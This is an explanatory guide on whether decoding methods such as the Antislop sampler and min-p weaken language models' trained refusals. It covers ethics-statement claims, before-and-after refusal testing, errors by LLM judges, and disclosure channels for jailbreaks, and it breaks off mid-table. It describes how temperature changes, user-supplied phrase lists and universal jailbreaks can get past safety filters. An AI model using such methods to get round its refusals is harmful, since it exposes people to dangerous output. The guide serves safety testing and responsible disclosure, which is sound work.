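The usual way to block a word is to ban its first token, which causes a lot of accidental damage. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "cat" also removes every other word that begins with that token. The Antislop sampler instead waits until the complete phrase has appeared. It keeps a record of the tokens chosen so far and the probabilities at each step, and it searches the text for listed phrases as the model writes. When it finds one, it goes back to the position where the phrase began, lowers the probability of the phrase's first token, and draws again. The reduction depends on a setting s, the ban strength, which runs from 0 to 1:

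new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Suppose the first token of a listed phrase had a probability of 0.5, and the only alternatives had 0.3 and 0.2. With s at 0.1, the multiplier is 10^(−1), or 0.1, so 0.5 falls to 0.05. The three numbers now add up to 0.55, and dividing each by that total gives about 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36.

| Ban strength s | Multiplier | Listed phrase | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
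|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Before drawing the replacement, the sampler applies min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced to keep varied text coherent. Min-p excludes every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. With that fraction at 0.1, the listed phrase can still be selected in the second row, where the cut-off is about 0.055, but not in the third, where it is about 0.059. In this example, a small increase in ban strength blocks the phrase completely instead of only making it less likely.

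The sampler can keep a listed phrase when the model has no good alternative. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user asking for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", only 0.0005. A ban strength of 0.2 cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, so min-p excludes it and "Tapestry" stays. The sampler then ignores that occurrence to avoid backtracking to it forever. Paech and colleagues call this soft banning. They report that at a strength of 0.4 the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary writing but still allowed them when a prompt explicitly required them, and that at a strength of 1 it removed them all.

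The program matches strings of characters, and none of these steps depends on what a listed phrase means. It therefore treats a tired metaphor, a proper name and a medical warning the same way.

### The Antislop ethics statement

Paech and colleagues published their paper in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the paper's ethics statement, they report that they used public data, collected no personally identifying information and did not need an institutional review board. They also warn that the tools could accidentally suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles. A phrase that is normal in one community could look overused if the human comparison text contains little writing from that community. They add that people may use the tools to evade AI-text detection, since stock phrases help readers recognise machine-written text.

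Paech and colleagues make the list readable so that people can vet it, use soft banning by default, and include a whitelist of terms that the automatic process may not ban. They also recommend that somebody review any list before a product uses it. These precautions help an operator who wants to avoid mistakes, so they address the harm to dialects reasonably well. They do little to stop someone who wants to evade detection, because that person would be the one reviewing the list.

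The sentence about safety filters describes no precaution, though a hurried reader could mistake it for one because it comes directly after the precautions. Paech and colleagues make a version of the design claim with "do not target" and the intention claim with "are not intended to bypass". They do not say that they tested the effect on safety filters or that other people would find misuse difficult. They do not define "model safety filters", which could mean trained refusals, classifier filters or both. They also do not mention that a user might fill the list with something other than clichés.

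### Which claims the Antislop researchers can make

Paech and colleagues can claim that they did not intend their method to target safety filters. Everything in the paper is consistent with this, from the creative-writing prompts to the measures of style.

The researchers can say that the lists they compiled were not designed to target safety filters, once they have checked them. A list built from fiction should contain few phrases that matter to safety, but expressions of caution or concern could appear in both stories and refusals. Checking the list for these would take about an afternoon. The claim is harder to apply to the sampler itself because it has no target until someone supplies a list. Saying that the sampler "does not target safety filters" is therefore true but not very informative.

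The paper's experiments cannot support the test claim because none of them measures refusals. They cover general knowledge, school mathematics, the quality of short and long pieces of writing, the variety of vocabulary, and the share of listed phrases removed. A modest extra experiment with the default list would provide the missing evidence for the sampler, but not for everything the researchers call "our methods". They also present Final Token Preference Optimization, a training procedure that permanently changes a model's parameters so that it avoids listed phrases. The trained model may behave differently from the original model running with the sampler, so it needs a separate test. Results from one model may also not hold for another. Llama 3.3 70B was more sensitive to this training than the other models, and the researchers had to restrict the training to a single part of the model.

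The researchers can't support the resistance claim, because the user supplies the list. Changing the list requires no programming, and the researchers cannot vet lists they never see. The other three claims could all be true of the sampler with its default list while a stranger uses the same code for another purpose. That person might gain little, but the researchers would need evidence of that before claiming resistance. They also can't call other kinds of list unforeseeable, because they propose suppressing toxic text as future work.

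It would be unfair to hold the makers of a general-purpose tool responsible for every use of it. This is a good reason to let them publish the sampler, but it doesn't justify accepting a broader assurance than the evidence supports.

Paech and colleagues could also have made a narrower claim about marginal risk. They cite an existing feature of ExLlama, software for running language models, that goes back and blocks any strings the user provides. If a test showed that Antislop was no more effective than this feature at weakening refusals, they could say that their sampler added little to public tools. This claim would be useful to a reviewer and would not require the researchers to predict how other people will use the sampler.

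### Statements in nine other decoding papers

Researchers handled the same issue differently in nine other papers published between 2019 and 2026. These papers are too few and too varied in purpose to show how common any practice is.

A paper's age affects how much discussion of safety one can expect from it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, has no ethics statement. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which favours tokens that are more probable under a large model than under a small one, has a limitations section that covers only tasks such as summarisation and translation. Both papers experimented on models such as GPT-2, which had no trained refusals to weaken. Leaving out safety would be harder to excuse in a paper that tests its sampler on a modern chat model.

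*DExperts* (2021) is the most direct about reuse. Its method adjusts a language model's probabilities using two further models, an "expert" trained on the desired kind of text and an "anti-expert" trained on the undesired kind. The paper acknowledges that any controllable detoxification method carries a risk of dual use and that people could use this one to generate hateful text. Its results make that risk credible. In the sentiment experiments, changing the sign of one setting switched the direction from positive to negative, and steering towards negative text seemed to be easier. The paper does not claim that the method resists such reuse, and these results would not have supported that claim.

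Other statements are so general that they would fit almost any sampler. *A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation* (2023) warns that outputs may be offensive or toxic and suggests checking for toxicity afterwards. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) attributes harmful content partly to "intentional misuse by users", but this is a remark about language models in general. *Beyond Truncation* (2026), which presents a sampler called ME-Decoding, discusses risks at greater length, including misinformation and malicious text at scale, and encourages practitioners to evaluate safety. The researchers had already run their sampler on three chat models at three temperatures, using tests of mathematics, science and conversation, so they could have added a refusal test with fairly little extra work. Without one, everyone who adopts the sampler has to run their own.

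Nguyen and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem. They write that high-temperature text generation may increase the risk of circumventing safety training, but that "in practice, we are not aware of such instances". The value of that statement depends on how hard they looked, and they cite no search or experiment. Howard and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that had already found that changing temperature and similar settings could substantially raise the rate of harmful answers. That evidence was available to Nguyen and colleagues, since the version of their paper containing the statement cites work from 2025. Allen Roush is an author of the min-p, Antislop and refusal-gated decoding papers, and the last supplies the kind of measurement the other two lack.

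The remaining paper concerns value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues designed to make answers safer. They discuss its social benefits but not its possible misuse. The method's protective purpose strongly supports the intention claim but has no bearing on the resistance claim.

The table shows what each ethics or impact statement covers. For papers without one, the entry refers to the nearest equivalent passage, if any.

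| Paper | Year | Mentions misuse | Mentions safety filters | Offers a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* | 2019 | No statement | No statement | No |
| *DExperts* | 2021 | Yes, hateful text | No | Toxicity, not refusals |
| *Contrastive Decoding* | 2022 | No, limitations only | No | No |
| *A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation* | 2023 | No, only harmful output | Suggests toxicity checks | None in the statement |
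| Nguyen and colleagues | 2024 | Yes, misleading or harmful content | Yes, a possible effect on safety training | None in the statement |
| Paech and colleagues | 2025 | Yes, evasion of AI-text detection | Yes, the assurance | None in the statement |
| *Min-k Sampling* | 2026 | Yes, in general terms | No | None in the statement |
| *Beyond Truncation* | 2026 | Yes, malicious text at scale | No, but advises safety evaluation | No |
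| Einbinder and colleagues | 2026 | No, only benefits | Yes, the method is one | Harmlessness of answers |
| Howard and colleagues | 2026 | Yes, in the introduction | Yes, the paper's subject | Refusals |

Whether a paper in this group mentions misuse has little to do with whether it tests for it. The only researchers who ran safety tests were those who set out to make text safer. Researchers working on general-purpose samplers warn about harmful content more often than they consider whether their own method affects refusals. A reader learns more about that effect from the one cautious sentence on min-p than from a full paragraph on misinformation.

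### Model wordings, from weakest to strongest

These wordings are for an imaginary sampler that avoids clichés and accepts a list from its user. The figures are invented. Authors who make only the intention claim should add that they ran no test, so that readers do not assume one:

> We developed this sampler to reduce clichés in fiction. We did not intend it to weaken trained refusals or classifier filters, and we have not measured its effect on either.

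The design claim should identify what the authors inspected and where their knowledge stops:

> Nothing in the sampler's code singles out refusals. We read the default list of 1,000 phrases and removed those that also occur in refusals or safety warnings. Users can replace this list, and we have reviewed only the default.

For the test claim, the wording should give the result and its uncertainty as well as the conditions:

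> We sent 1,000 harmful requests to one open-weight model, in English and without a classifier filter. The harmful compliance rate was 4.0% with ordinary sampling and 4.3% with our default list at a ban strength of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.0.

Authors with these figures should not summarize them as "our sampler does not weaken refusals", because the data do not exclude a rise of 2 points, which would mean 50% more harmful answers.

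The resistance claim needs evidence from people who tried to misuse the method, and even then it should stop short of a guarantee:

Three programmers from outside the project each spent two days trying to make the sampler weaken refusals. None achieved a higher harmful compliance rate than the best public tool did on the same model and requests, though others may.

If the authors have no such evidence, or if a user-supplied list decides what the method does, they can state the limit openly:

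> Users choose which phrases this sampler avoids, so we cannot rule out its use against safety filters. Public tools already block phrases in a similar way. We have not measured whether ours makes misuse easier.

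## Testing whether a method weakens a model's refusals

One of the four possible meanings of the assurance is that tests found no weakening, and a before-and-after test provides the evidence for this claim. Even a sampler unrelated to safety is worth testing, because earlier research found that ordinary decoding settings can make open-weight models less safe. A large effect is easy to detect, but a small one is hard to distinguish from run-to-run variation in the model's refusals and mistakes by the programs that score them.

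### Setting up the comparison

The test needs models with trained refusals, preferably from more than one developer. Howard and colleagues used seven chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. An author with less computing power could use two or three, starting with those people are most likely to combine with the new sampler. Researchers should switch off any classifier filter so that the result reflects only trained refusals.

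The harmful requests should come from an established public set, such as HarmBench, StrongREJECT or JailbreakBench, so that other researchers can repeat the test and have less reason to suspect the author of choosing easy requests. The author also needs harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Without them, a method that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score. Howard and colleagues combined three public sets into 2,650 requests, of which a model should refuse 1,300 and answer 1,350.

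Testers run each request through the model with the default decoder and again with the new one. "Default" should mean the settings people would otherwise use. If the author recommends a sampler at temperature 2, the main comparison is with ordinary sampling at the model's usual temperature, which may be 1. An extra run of ordinary sampling at temperature 2 helps show whether the sampler or the temperature caused a change.

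Everything else should stay the same, including the software, the system prompt and the maximum length of an answer. Howard and colleagues stopped each answer at 128 tokens. That is usually enough to recognise a refusal, but it can cut off harmful help that would come later.

Running the default decoder twice and comparing the results is also useful, because it shows how much refusals vary without the new method. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, repeated requests five times at temperature 0, where a model should in principle give the same text every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 73.4% of requests and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware. A change in refusals can be attributed to a new method only if it is larger than this background variation.

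Before running the test, researchers should write down which setting is the main one and how large a rise in compliance with harmful requests would count as negligible. Someone who tests 20 settings of a harmless sampler at the usual 5% significance level can expect about one to look harmful by chance.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest scoring program searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but it works badly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase-matching detector labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the answers that a language model classified as unsafe. Researchers therefore usually give the request and the answer to a second language model, called a judge, with written instructions for classifying them.

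A test that sorts answers only into refusals and help has too few categories, because high temperatures can produce garbled text, which is neither. Larsen found the lowest rate of harmful compliance, 3.0%, at his highest temperature, and suggests that incoherent answers may explain it. Counting garbled answers as refusals would make a sampler that garbles its output look safe. These answers need their own category, as in Howard and colleagues' test, and so does partial help hedged with warnings.

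The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of decoder. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1%. But Llama classified 5.6% of the answers as full help, and Claude classified 8.3%. A researcher who used Llama before changing the decoder and Claude afterward would find a rise of almost 3 percentage points even if the answers were identical.

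Human annotators have to check the judge by reading a sample of answers from both decoders, without knowing which decoder produced each answer or how the judge labeled it. The author then counts the refusals that the judge wrongly flagged as harmful and the harmful answers that it missed.

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, reports a check of this kind on 500 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. In all 43 wrongly flagged answers, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous. A sampler that makes refusals longer or more varied could therefore appear to weaken them.

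Adding more judges may not solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for 6,642 answers to direct requests and deliberate attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four established judges did little better than chance, and for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. The researchers included only answers that another judge had already flagged, so these were hard cases, and the results don't show how often the judges mislabel plain refusals. But flagged answers determine the result of a before-and-after test, so people should read as many of them as possible.

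The sample should also cover every category of harm in the test. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges recognised explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

### A worked example

Suppose an author sends 400 harmful requests to a model and collects one answer to each request with the default decoder and one with the new method. The model helps with 12 requests under the default decoder and 21 under the new method, and 9 requests are in both groups.

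| | New method helps | New method refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default helps | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Default refuses | 12 | 376 | 388 |
| Total | 21 | 379 | 400 |

The harmful compliance rate rises from 3.0% to 5.25%. The 385 requests on which the decoders agree say nothing about which is safer, so the test depends on the other 15. If the method had no effect, each of those 15 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of 3 or fewer on one particular side is:

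(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) ÷ 32,768 = 0.0176

Doubling this probability to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.035. This procedure is called the exact McNemar test. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from 0.4 to 4.1 percentage points, so the data suggest some weakening, but its size is very uncertain.

Pairing the requests makes the test more sensitive. If the author treated the results as two unrelated groups of 400 requests, the p-value would be about 0.11. Using more requests also makes the test more sensitive. With 100 requests and similar proportions, the paired results might differ on only 4 requests, 1 in one direction and 3 in the other, for a p-value of 0.625. The 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench would therefore be too few to detect an effect of this size.

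The same calculation applies to needless refusals of the harmless look-alikes. The author should report both this rate and the rate of harmful answers, since one may fall as the other rises.

### When the judge creates the difference

In the worked example, suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of the new method's refusals and none of the default's. That adds about 8 false cases to the new method's total, which accounts for nearly all of the difference of 9. The true counts would be about 13 and 12. If the judge made this mistake equally often with both methods, both rates would be too high, but the errors would mostly cancel out in the comparison.

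False alarms can differ greatly between two conditions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared answers from AI agents with and without stored memories, and human annotators checked 855 pairs.

| | Without memory | With memory | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 35 of 772 | 112 of 678 | |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20.2 points |
| Unsafe according to people | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11.0 points |

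Memory did make the answers less safe, but the judge's errors nearly doubled the apparent effect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are almost equal, even a modest leftover bias can make one look better than the other. According to its checklist, researchers should justify any assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for both systems.

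An author can correct for known errors. The standard formula is:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers that the judge flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful answers that it catches. If the judge catches 95% of harmful answers under both decoders, correcting for its errors lowers the new method's rate of harmful answers from 5.25% to 3.5%. The default's rate, which includes no false alarms, rises from 3.0% to 3.2%, so the gap between them shrinks from 2.25 points to about 0.3.

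*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating these error rates on answers that both people and the judge have labelled, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final confidence interval. This uncertainty can be large. Four false alarms among 200 refusals give an estimate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or from 2 to 20 false cases in the worked example.

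For a test this small, having people read all 33 flagged answers is simpler and removes most false alarms. They should also read a random sample of each decoder's unflagged answers to look for harmful help the judge missed.

### Temperature and random seeds

Larsen's study shows how much refusals vary when the method stays the same. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the sampler's random choices) at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The next table gives this share for the five seeds at a single temperature.

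| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These figures overstate how often a refusal turns into real help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose labels changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4% across all 20 combinations. The judge also caused some of the variation. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and for 9 of those requests the judge gave the same text different labels. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by judging identical answers only once.

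The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. A request was unstable if its most common label covered fewer than 80% of the runs. This was true of 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material and none of the 15 about self-harm. A sampler could therefore change the overall rate by affecting only the copyright requests, which is a reason to report results by category.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, and more at higher temperatures. This advice matters most for learning how the model treats a particular request. In an average over hundreds of requests, some of these errors cancel out, and adding requests usually helps more than repeating them. Anyone who collects ten answers per request should average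 them for each request first, because answers to the same request are not independent.

Several other studies found that temperature matters more than other settings. In *SafeChain* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's safety score fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p and top-k made little difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern even in models with extra safety training. These models' compliance with harmful requests on one set of attacks rose sharply above temperature 0.8, while top-p and top-k had milder effects.

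*Code Red!* (2025), by contrast, adjusted temperature, top-p, top-k and a repetition penalty on ten models, looking for the settings that made answers to programming requests most harmful, and found no large effect. It tried only ten combinations per model, so it could have missed a harmful one. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that every change in decoding weakens every model.

### Failures too rare for a small test

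A model's failure rate can be above zero even if a test finds no failures. If a model gave harmful help in 1% of answers, the chance of seeing no harmful help in 300 independent answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. An author who finds no failures in 300 answers can say, with 95% confidence, that the true average rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers approximates this limit well, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 answers with no failures.

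A 1% rate of failure to refuse can matter when people can try again. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of failure, 100 tries have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one failure. An average of 1% could also mean that the model always helps with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, in which case trying again makes no difference. Testers can distinguish these cases only by sampling repeated responses to the same request.

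Howard and colleagues collected ten answers to each request at temperature 2. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the requests it refused under greedy decoding received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Neither this figure nor their overall figure for lost refusals measures how often the models complied with harmful requests.

For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak wording, to five models and collected 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one answer their judge classified as harmful.

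| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models with the same greedy result turned out to differ by 10 points. The judge's errors matter a great deal here, because a false-alarm rate of only 1 in 10,000 would alone produce at least one flagged answer for about 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate was lower than that on Olmo's answers, but it might not have been on the other models' answers.

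*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. Angell and colleagues estimate probabilities with importance sampling, which draws from a source in which the rare event is more common and then gives each result less weight to compensate. The method matched the estimates from plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could measure a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The weighting requires the exact probability of each finished answer, which is hard to calculate for a sampler such as Antislop, which goes back and rewrites text.

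*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and devotes more samples to partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. Neither technique is necessary for a first test. Most authors can learn enough by choosing a few dozen requests at random and collecting 100 or more answers to each under both decoders.

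### What to publish and what to withhold

The paper should give enough detail for another researcher to repeat the test: the model versions, the public request sets, the decoding settings, the number of answers per request and the judge's instructions. For each model, it should report the four counts in the paired table, the needless refusals, the garbled answers and the results of the human check, with confidence intervals. Totals by category of harm are also useful if the categories are large enough.

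The author should withhold the harmful completions, because readers can assess the result without them. Larsen shows how to describe individual cases safely. For one request for a copyrighted passage, he reports 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers out of 20, but prints neither the request nor the text. It is also best to leave out a list of the exact requests that succeed only with the new method, since it would serve mainly as a guide to misuse.

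Withholding the text makes it harder for readers to check the judge. The author can let a reviewer or another researcher read a sample under an agreement not to share it, and can store the rest securely until the review ends. Anyone with the same open-weight model and public requests could generate similar answers, so withholding the text limits the spread of harmful material but doesn't prevent misuse. If the test shows that the method weakens refusals, the author should warn the affected developers before publishing the figures.

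### What a clean result cannot show

A test that finds no weakening of refusals applies only to the models tested. Howard and colleagues gave every model the same requests, but the models differed widely in how many refusals they kept at temperature 2. Even for a single model, the result depends on the requests. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models, and some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also found that the probability of a rare failure varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts, although it studied a different problem, the excessive use of computing resources, in 12 models.

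A method that leaves refusals intact at one setting may weaken them at another. On JailbreakBench, Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.7% of its refusals from greedy decoding at temperature 1, 98.6% at 1.5 and 92.0% at 2. Someone who tested only at 1 and 1.5 would not have predicted the drop at 2. The author should test the recommended value and both ends of the range that the software allows.

A test of trained refusals does not measure how well classifier filters work. To test a classifier, the author can run the harmful answers from both decoders through it and compare the shares it catches. In the worked example, one decoder produced only 12 such answers and the other 21, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

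Written refusals also don't reliably show what a model does when it can use tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models harmful requests and a tool for fetching web pages. In 33.6% of the cases where a model used the tool, it also wrote a refusal. A judge that saw only the text might have counted those cases as safe, so an author who expects people to use the sampler in AI agents has to examine the agents' actions separately.

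Users who adapt the method are the hardest case, because the harmful compliance rate reported in the paper no longer applies once they replace the list of phrases or the scoring model.

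## Telling model developers before publication

An author who finds that a decoding method weakens a model's refusals may know something that the model's developer does not. The author must decide whether to tell the developer before publication, and whether to delay the paper so that the developer can respond. Telling the developer only takes an email with the results attached. A delay can make the author miss a conference, so it is worthwhile only if somebody could use the time to protect people.

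Some findings don't justify delaying publication. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) found that refusals in some small open-weight models depended heavily on how a request was formatted. DeLeeuw published this openly because anyone could observe it with standard tests, but recommends coordinated disclosure for a new mechanism that people could exploit, such as a way to disable refusals from inside the model. By that standard, an author could publish immediately if a sampler weakens refusals about as much as a higher temperature does, but should wait if it weakens them far more than any public tool. The developer is worth telling in both cases, since it may never have run the test.

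### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed delay. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) trace the practice in computer security to CERT/CC, a coordination centre that since 1988 has taken reports, arranged fixes with the affected companies and then published advisories. Language researchers have not widely adopted the practice. None of the 80 security papers that Lent and colleagues surveyed declared coordinated disclosure.

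The author begins by listing everyone who could reduce the harm. For a sampler, that usually means the developer of each affected model, companies that host those models for customers, and the maintainers of any software that is about to include the sampler. If the right contact is hard to find, the author can look in security.txt files (standard files that give a website's security contact), on platforms that run bug bounties (programmes that pay for reports of flaws), and through ordinary web searches. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked in these places for the reporting policies of 264 AI companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

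The report should let someone unfamiliar with the work repeat the test, so it needs the code and the test details that will go into the paper. It also helps to suggest a remedy, such as a lower default strength for the sampler. Piao and colleagues found three companies that ask for a suggested remedy. The author should leave harmful completions out of the first email, but can send a few later if the developer asks for them and provides a secure way to receive them. The report should also state what the paper will say and when the author plans to publish it.

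The usual wait before publishing a software flaw is 90 days, which Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes as the industry standard. Anthropic applies this deadline to flaws that Claude finds in other people's software, not to reports it receives from outsiders, so an author can propose 90 days but can't assume Anthropic has agreed.

How long to delay publication depends on the fix. In June 2026, Anthropic trained and deployed a new classifier filter within three weeks of a dispute over one of its models, although it was under unusual pressure. Retraining a model so that it still refuses under a new sampler would probably take longer. A reasonable author might offer 90 days, publish sooner if the developer finishes early or does not intend to act, and agree to an extension only for a specific fix with a set date.

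Developers sometimes don't reply to reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they received only an automated reply. An author who hears nothing for two weeks can try a second address or a personal contact, and after a month can ask CERT/CC for help. If the developer still hasn't replied by the planned publication date, the author can publish, because a developer should not be able to block a paper by ignoring email. The author should keep a record of each attempt to make contact and still leave out details that would help only an attacker.

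When a method affects several developers, the author should tell them all on the same day and give them the same publication date. Otherwise, one company's fix could alert attackers while the others are still unprepared. Confidentiality rules can complicate this. In its security bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to a third party without its written confirmation, but allows them to report similar flaws to other organisations. An author can therefore send each company a report about its own model, but should ask a company before sharing its model's results with another.

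### When copies cannot be recalled

A 90-day wait makes sense when a developer can get a fix to the people at risk before the details become public. This is often possible with a hosted service, because the company can change it for all users at once. The wait doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and someone who wants weaker refusals has no reason to replace their copy.

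Delaying publication can still protect people who use the model through another company's product, because it gives that company time to adjust its safeguards. A company that wants the prose the sampler produces can choose a milder setting, and a developer preparing a new version of the model can include the sampler in its refusal tests. If these are the only people who would benefit, a month may be enough. Waiting longer would do little to stop a skilled user who has downloaded the model.

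Reporting a decoding method that bypasses safety filters is awkward because the best-developed reporting channels belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newest models are the least exposed to such methods. Google and Meta release the open-weight Gemma and Llama models, on which anyone can run a new sampler, but neither company accepts jailbreak reports through its vulnerability programme.

### Where a report can go in late 2026

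OpenAI pays for jailbreaks mainly in biology. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later frontier models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To earn it, a researcher must defeat a set biosafety challenge with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. For the earlier programme, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* lists all prompts, completions, findings and communications as covered by the agreement.

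OpenAI's more general Safety Bug Bounty also excludes jailbreaks, according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete remedy. A small rise in harmful compliance under an unusual sampler would be unlikely to qualify.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a similar biology programme. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's Constitutional Classifiers and produces detailed answers to a confidential set of harmful questions. Accepted researchers get free access to a model for testing. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and get Anthropic's consent before disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme, even one the company has already fixed.

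In mid-2026, Anthropic opened a different kind of channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once the timing is agreed, and report the same technique to other affected companies. The programme pays nothing. Its terms suit academic research much better than those of the biology bounties, but it covers only one model and one type of harm.

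Researchers can email Anthropic about findings that fit neither programme. Its security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but Anthropic provides an address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Email is the most natural route for an author who finds that a sampler weakens refusals in an older Claude model that still accepts sampling settings.

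Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address, which sent Barton-Cooper an automated reply. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. The two researchers tried these and found a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form, but nowhere to describe a technique and no promise of a response. An author running Gemma on a private machine does not have the thumbs-down button.

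Authors should read the confidentiality terms before they submit anything. Someone who reports a sampler through a bounty programme may need the company's permission to publish their paper on it. It is safer to get written consent to publish first, or to use a channel without a non-disclosure agreement. The money is unlikely to be worth the risk, since the biology bounties pay for universal jailbreaks and few ordinary samplers would qualify.

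### Reporting policies at 264 AI companies

In a study that appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from product lists in nine AI categories and collected their policies up to August 2025. They found that 36% of the companies had no public channel for reporting flaws, 40% ran bug bounties, about 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies offered only a contact. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI flaws or products, and only 8% lacked a channel.

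The study also counted which AI flaws companies declared eligible. The table shows a selection.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
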